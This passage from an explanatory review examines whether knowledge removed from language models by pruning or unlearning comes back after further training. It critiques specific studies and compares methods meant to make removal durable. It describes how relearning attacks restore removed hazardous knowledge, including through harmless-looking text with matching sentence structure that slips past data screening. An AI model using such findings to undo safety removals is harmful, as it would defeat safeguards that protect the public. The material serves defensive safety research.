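Lo and colleagues interpret "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as the relearned concept of location, and "Bronze" and "Egyptian" as the return of the neuron's original concept. But the neuron was already mixed, since its first list included a year, a metal, a horse breed and a nationality, which have little in common. The final list is more uniform, with four of its five words describing where someone or something comes from. This suggests that retraining made neuron 4148 less polysemantic.

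The neuron seems to have ended up responding to nationalities, which the retraining data also label, and may not have relearned places. "Maltese" and "Malaysian" belong to CoNLL-2003's miscellaneous class, not its location class. "Damascus" and "Nuremberg" are place names, but both had left the list by the eighth epoch.

The return of "Bronze" is also weak evidence. The researchers scale the scores so that the top word has 1.0, and at two epochs the fifth and last word on the list still had 0.959. A word at 0.95 would have missed the list while activating the neuron almost as strongly, so "Bronze" could have dropped out and come back with hardly any change in the neuron.

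The test with people's names gives a better example. Before pruning, the top words of neuron 2405 were "exist", "investment", "halt", "substitution" and "dog". After two epochs they included "Hoover" and "Spencer", while "exist" stayed first through all eight epochs. The neuron appears to have added names to something it already responded to. Finding out whether this is typical would require counting how many concepts each neuron responds to before and after, and the preprint has only individual cases.

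The researchers also write that neurons drifted back towards their original concepts as retraining went on. In the test with people's names, average similarity rose in six of the seven layers between the second and eighth epochs, but by at most 0.045, and the researchers call the change not noticeable.

In the conference abstract, Lo and colleagues changed "demonstrates" to "suggests" for this claim about mixed neurons, and the evidence supports the weaker verb. They kept "reveal" for the moves to earlier layers and to neurons with similar meanings, though their evidence for those moves is no stronger.

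### A mechanism that returned to the same place

Chhabra et al. traced recovery with more direct methods and found that the function they studied returned to its original location. They tested the smallest GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", which the model should complete with "Rebecca". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved. Some detect that "Mark" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and "name mover" heads, including head 9 in layer 9, copy the remaining name to the output.

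The researchers damaged this mechanism by fine-tuning the model on bad data, without pruning anything. They wrote 6,360 sentences that ended with the wrong name, such as one in which Mark gave flowers to Mark. Before this training, the model scored the right name 3.55 higher than the repeated one on average. After five epochs, it scored the right name 11.06 lower. Head 9 had reversed its role and now promoted "Mark" and suppressed "Rebecca".

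They then retrained the model on correct sentences. Head 9 went back to copying the right name, more strongly than in the original model. The components they identified in the retrained model accounted for 96 per cent of its performance and resembled the original set, with some new heads added. They got a similar result with a second kind of bad data, in which a random name replaced the right one, and on another task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17" with a later year.

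The researchers identified these components by replacing the outputs of individual heads and measuring the effect on the answer. Unlike saliency, this tests whether the model uses a head. Their results cover only two tasks in one small model, but they are better evidence about location than the layer shares are.

The contrast suggests that where an ability returns depends on how it was lost. Bad data changed the weights of the name movers but left the heads available, so a small reversal of those changes could restore them. The same heads also grew stronger when Chhabra and colleagues trained an undamaged model on correct sentences, so training on this task seems to strengthen them even without prior damage. In the pruning experiment, if the zeros stayed in place during retraining, the method forced the model to use other neurons for whatever it regained.

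*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that mechanisms built mainly from attention heads change drastically during further training, while those in the MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, move little. But attention mechanisms do not always move permanently, since the name movers are attention heads and they returned to their old role. The paper's example of an MLP mechanism is factual knowledge of biology. If such knowledge tends to stay in place during ordinary training, the relocation that Lo and colleagues describe may happen only in models that have lost the relevant neurons.

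## Whether removed knowledge stays removed

The 2024 retraining taught the model the concept again, so the recovery doesn't show whether any of the original knowledge had survived pruning. Researchers have since developed stricter tests of removal and removal methods meant to pass them.

### The never-taught comparison

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material, and pruning is one way to attempt it. The ideal outcome is a model equivalent to a never-taught one, which developers train in the same way on everything except that material. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), turn this ideal into a test. They train both models further on the same data, then score them on removed material that the data leaves out. Removal is durable if

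unlearned model's score after further training ≤ never-taught model's score after the same training

To see why the comparison matters, suppose a model has learned the founding years of 100 villages on an imaginary island, and a developer removes that knowledge. The developer then teaches all 100 founding years to this model and to a second model that never learned them. The table shows how many years each model gets right.

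| Invented example | Before | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 0 | 70 | 92 | 98 |
| Never-taught model | 0 | 25 | 60 | 98 |

After one epoch, the unlearned model is 45 dates ahead of the never-taught model, which means the removal was incomplete. A test after four epochs would miss this difference, because the models are level by then. If the never-taught model had also reached 70 dates after one epoch and 92 after two, the removal would count as durable, even though nearly all the dates came back.

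The developer could also teach both models only 50 dates and ask about the other 50. The never-taught model could only guess, because one village's date can't be worked out from another's. If the unlearned model got 30 of them right, it must have kept those dates.

This stricter version works only for material that a model can't infer on its own. In Siddiqui and colleagues' work on image classifiers, the never-taught model still recognised nearly all the typical pictures of aeroplanes that they removed, so they had to use atypical pictures instead. Place names are probably more like the typical pictures, because a model can often infer them from the surrounding words.

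Even durable removal doesn't guarantee safety. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that a model might rebuild a dangerous ability by combining harmless knowledge that its developers left in place. A model that was never taught the ability could develop it in the same way.

### When someone teaches the material again

Removed knowledge might return after a model is trained on the same material again, on related material, or even on something unrelated. Lo and colleagues tested only the first case, where some return is to be expected.

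Later work has sometimes cited this result as evidence for more than it showed. Fazl Barez, one of the three researchers behind the 2024 experiment, also led the 2025 review. He and his colleagues list the experiment there among evidence that models relearn removed knowledge through "few-shot fine-tuning", or training on a handful of examples, but the 2024 retraining used the full dataset. They also cite it as evidence that models quickly relearn hazardous knowledge, although the experiment's concepts were places and people. Other studies support both claims better.

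Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, repeated the removal ten times to see whether a behaviour would keep returning. The model was DistilGPT-2, which Lo and colleagues had also pruned, and the behaviour was producing false statements on request. Kapelko used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activations as a mixture of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature got the score

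highest activation on false statements / (average activation on true statements + ε)

where ε is again a small constant. In each cycle, Kapelko deleted up to 50 of the top-scoring features, then trained the model for five epochs on false statements only. The score dropped sharply after each deletion and was back at its old level or higher by the start of the next cycle. Over the ten cycles, perplexity, which measures prediction error on ordinary text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

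Kapelko concludes that the behaviour is spread through the network and that the deleted features also had other useful functions. The experiment can't establish this. Perplexity rose mainly during the retraining, and repeated training on only false statements might harm a small model's general predictions even without deletions. Kapelko acknowledges that the experiment lacked a control run that deleted random features. A run with no deletions would also have helped. The score also compares a maximum with an average, so a feature that responds equally to true and false statements can still score well above 1.

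### When later training covers related material

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, kept the answers out of the later training. In one test, a model learned and then unlearned text about ten fictitious authors. The researchers then retrained it on some of that text, leaving out every passage that named a chosen book by each author. After light unlearning, the retrained model produced the missing titles more than 70 per cent of the time. The titles are invented, so the model must have kept some trace of them. Heavier unlearning made them harder to recover.

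Hu and colleagues asked models 70 questions about hazardous subjects and used another language model to grade the answers. One unlearned model averaged 1.27, then 6.2 after training on general public text that contained no direct answers. In a variant that changed fewer weights, unlearning lowered the grade from 5.92 to 1.67, and further training raised it to 5.2.

These grades may overstate how much hazardous knowledge returned. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the unlearned model's answer is barely readable, and such an answer would get a low grade even if the model had retained the knowledge. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model regaining the ability to write normal sentences. The test with invented titles doesn't have this weakness, because fluency alone isn't enough to produce a title.

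Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the sentence form of related text matters more than its subject in restoring removed knowledge. They made a model unlearn ten fictitious authors, then tried to bring back the authors' full names with two sets of questions and answers. One set included the same authors' names but asked for other facts about them, such as their birthplaces. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same wording as the removed questions.

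Training on the questions about different authors consistently brought back more of the removed names than training on the questions about the same authors. In one comparison, the questions about different authors brought some names back after a few updates, while the questions about the same authors brought back none even after long training.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by measuring how strongly unlearning suppressed the answer's stock phrasing, "The full name of the author is", and how strongly it suppressed the name itself. They found that it mostly suppressed the stock phrasing. Training on other authors restored the phrasing, and the name came back with it. They therefore recommend rewording the removed questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the model can't lower its score just by avoiding one phrase. After 50 steps of unlearning with reworded questions, the names did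 not return. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to remember.

### When later training is unrelated

Yoon and colleagues also re-examined a benchmark on which text about Harry Potter had seemed better than other text at restoring removed knowledge of the books. The earlier comparison had used different amounts of training for each dataset. With equal amounts, meaningless filler text worked about as well. However, the benchmark measures recovered knowledge by how many words a model's answers share with the original model's, so this result too may partly reflect recovered fluency. Yoon and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Deeb and Roger removed a model's knowledge of business and found that training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could undo the removal.

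The experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues is more conclusive, because image classifiers are small enough to train a second model that never saw the removed data. They tried to make a classifier forget 500 atypical aeroplane pictures. With several common unlearning methods, accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50 per cent, then rose to nearly 100 per cent after further training on the remaining pictures alone. The model that had never seen the 500 pictures stayed at about 50 per cent after the same further training.

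The remaining pictures included other aeroplanes, so the training was not completely unrelated. The effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers used pictures the model had not seen before. But the never-taught model's score stayed flat, so fresh learning cannot explain the effect. If language models behave similarly, a developer could accidentally undo a removal during routine updates.

### Making removal last

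Siddiqui and colleagues found that removal generally lasted better when the unlearning method moved the weights further from their original values. Adding random noise to every weight and then retraining on the permitted pictures was one method that worked well. However, the methods most resistant to relearning had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Pruning half of a model's neurons also changes many weights, so it might resist relearning better than methods that change them less, but the 2024 experiment lacked the control needed to tell.

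More recent methods try to make edits more precise rather than larger. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls the pruning of concept neurons "often brittle" and presents PISCES as an improvement. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), which Barez co-authored, introduced the method. PISCES breaks the weights of a model's MLPs into interpretable features, removes the features tied to a concept, such as baseball or uranium, and writes the result back into the weights. Because a feature can be spread over many neurons, this avoids deleting whole neurons that also serve other concepts.

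On Google's Gemma 2, PISCES left the model with 14.3 per cent of its original accuracy on the target concepts. The researchers then trained the model on text that covered the concepts but excluded the test answers. Accuracy returned to 51.5 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent for the next most effective method. On Meta's Llama 3.1 it returned to 65.4 per cent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for improvement. PISCES improves on other methods mainly in how well the removal lasts. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) compared it on eight concepts with RMU, an older method that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted material, and the two did about equally well before any relearning.

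Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why removal is so easy to reverse. They split a model's activations into components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. Unlearning mainly changed the few dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Their approximate formula is

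share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along a component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose, for illustration, that cT = 3. A component with variance 1 recovers 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent, while one with variance 0.01 recovers only 3 per cent.

Minor component unlearning ignores the dominant components when it calculates what to change. It was tested on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, with the model retrained on 80 per cent of the removed material and tested on the rest. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 57.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and its later scores were as follows.

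| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with minor components | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| Strongest existing combination | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| The same combination with minor components | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The method cut the relearning gain from 17 points to 5.7 when added to the strongest combination. About half of that improvement comes from a higher starting score, and the rest from a final score that was 5.6 points lower. Guessing would give 25 per cent on these four-option questions, so the final score of 31.6 suggests that little usable knowledge returned. A model never taught the material might also score slightly above 25, from general knowledge of computing. The method hardly helped when added to RMU alone.

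*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps existing unlearning objectives but changes how training updates the weights. Most training methods adjust each weight separately, while a spectral update treats a whole matrix of weights together. If the gradient, which indicates how to change the weights, has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far in the stronger direction. An ideal spectral update moves them equally far in both. This puts more of the change into weak directions, which may help for much the same reason as minor component unlearning does.

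Choi and colleagues also compared unlearned models with a never-taught model. They had models unlearn a tenth of a dataset about fictitious authors, then retrained them on a random tenth of the removed part. They measured how much knowledge returned by how much of an answer a model had to be given before it could complete the rest. Spectral updates reduced how much returned for all three unlearning objectives they tried. With negative preference optimisation, which makes the removed answers less likely than they were in the original model, the unlearned model stayed close to the never-taught one throughout.

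That result comes closest to durable removal as defined above. But the models had learned about these authors in a short round of fine-tuning. Knowledge that appeared in many forms in a model's original, general training text may be harder to remove, and training a comparison model that was never taught it takes far more compute.

A model that scores well immediately after unlearning can still relearn what was removed. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, describe a method that makes a model uncertain about the removed text, stops once it is uncertain enough, and repeatedly repairs damage to everything else. It beat the other methods on most of their tests. They then retrained the models on the removed data for one epoch. The combined score for forgetting and general usefulness fell by an average of 69 per cent for BLADE and 61 per cent for its closest rival, PDU. These figures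 come from a single run per setting. A model that had never seen the data would also learn something from it, so the fall doesn't show how much knowledge BLADE had failed to remove.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that their method, BLADE, changes the model only just enough to hide the data. The design makes this plausible, because BLADE freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Switching those off restores the original model. The researchers present this as useful to developers who want to reverse a removal, but it also means the original weights still hold the knowledge.

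### Preventing the learning

Another approach is to keep the model from learning the knowledge at all. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Except for whatever the filter missed, these models had never been taught this material. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and they showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information when it appeared in a prompt, for example through a search tool.

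Filtering requires developers to decide what to exclude before an expensive training run, and to label an enormous amount of text correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) addresses labelling errors with selective gradient masking, which restricts updates from text labelled as unwanted to a reserved set of parameters that the developer deletes after training. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, relearning the removed biology knowledge took seven times as many steps after this method as after RMU.

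Selective gradient masking controls where most of the unwanted knowledge goes during training, so unlike concept pruning, it does not require a search of the finished model. However, it can't help with a model that already exists.

### Monitoring and editing again

For existing models, Lo and colleagues recommend monitoring for the return of removed concepts and editing the model again during retraining. Saliency, the measure they use, would be a poor way to detect a concept's return, because some neurons always rank highest whether or not the concept is present. It would be more informative to ask the model questions about the removed material that the retraining data does not answer, especially if its answers are compared with those of a model that was never taught the material.

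Each further edit also requires a new search for the features to block. When Kapelko kept blocking the features identified in the first cycle, perplexity rose to 120 after one round of retraining, because the retraining had changed what those features represented. Monitoring had a similar problem, because the function could move back into features that Kapelko had already counted as removed. This made the score misleadingly low until Kapelko corrected for it.

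Some evidence suggests that repeated editing need not ruin a model. BLADE's combined score stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 in tests that included four successive removals of news articles, while PDU's fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two. But each removal targeted new material, so the tests don't show what happens when a developer removes the same material repeatedly.

Both recommendations depend on who controls later training. A developer who keeps the weights private can test the model after every update and repeat the removal before anyone uses it. One who lets customers fine-tune a model through an online service can do the same after each job, though this takes extra work. Yoon and colleagues point out that screening customers' data by subject would not be enough, because harmless-looking text with the right sentence structure can also restore removed material. A developer who has published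 the weights can do neither, since anyone can retrain a copy privately, so the removal has to be durable before release.
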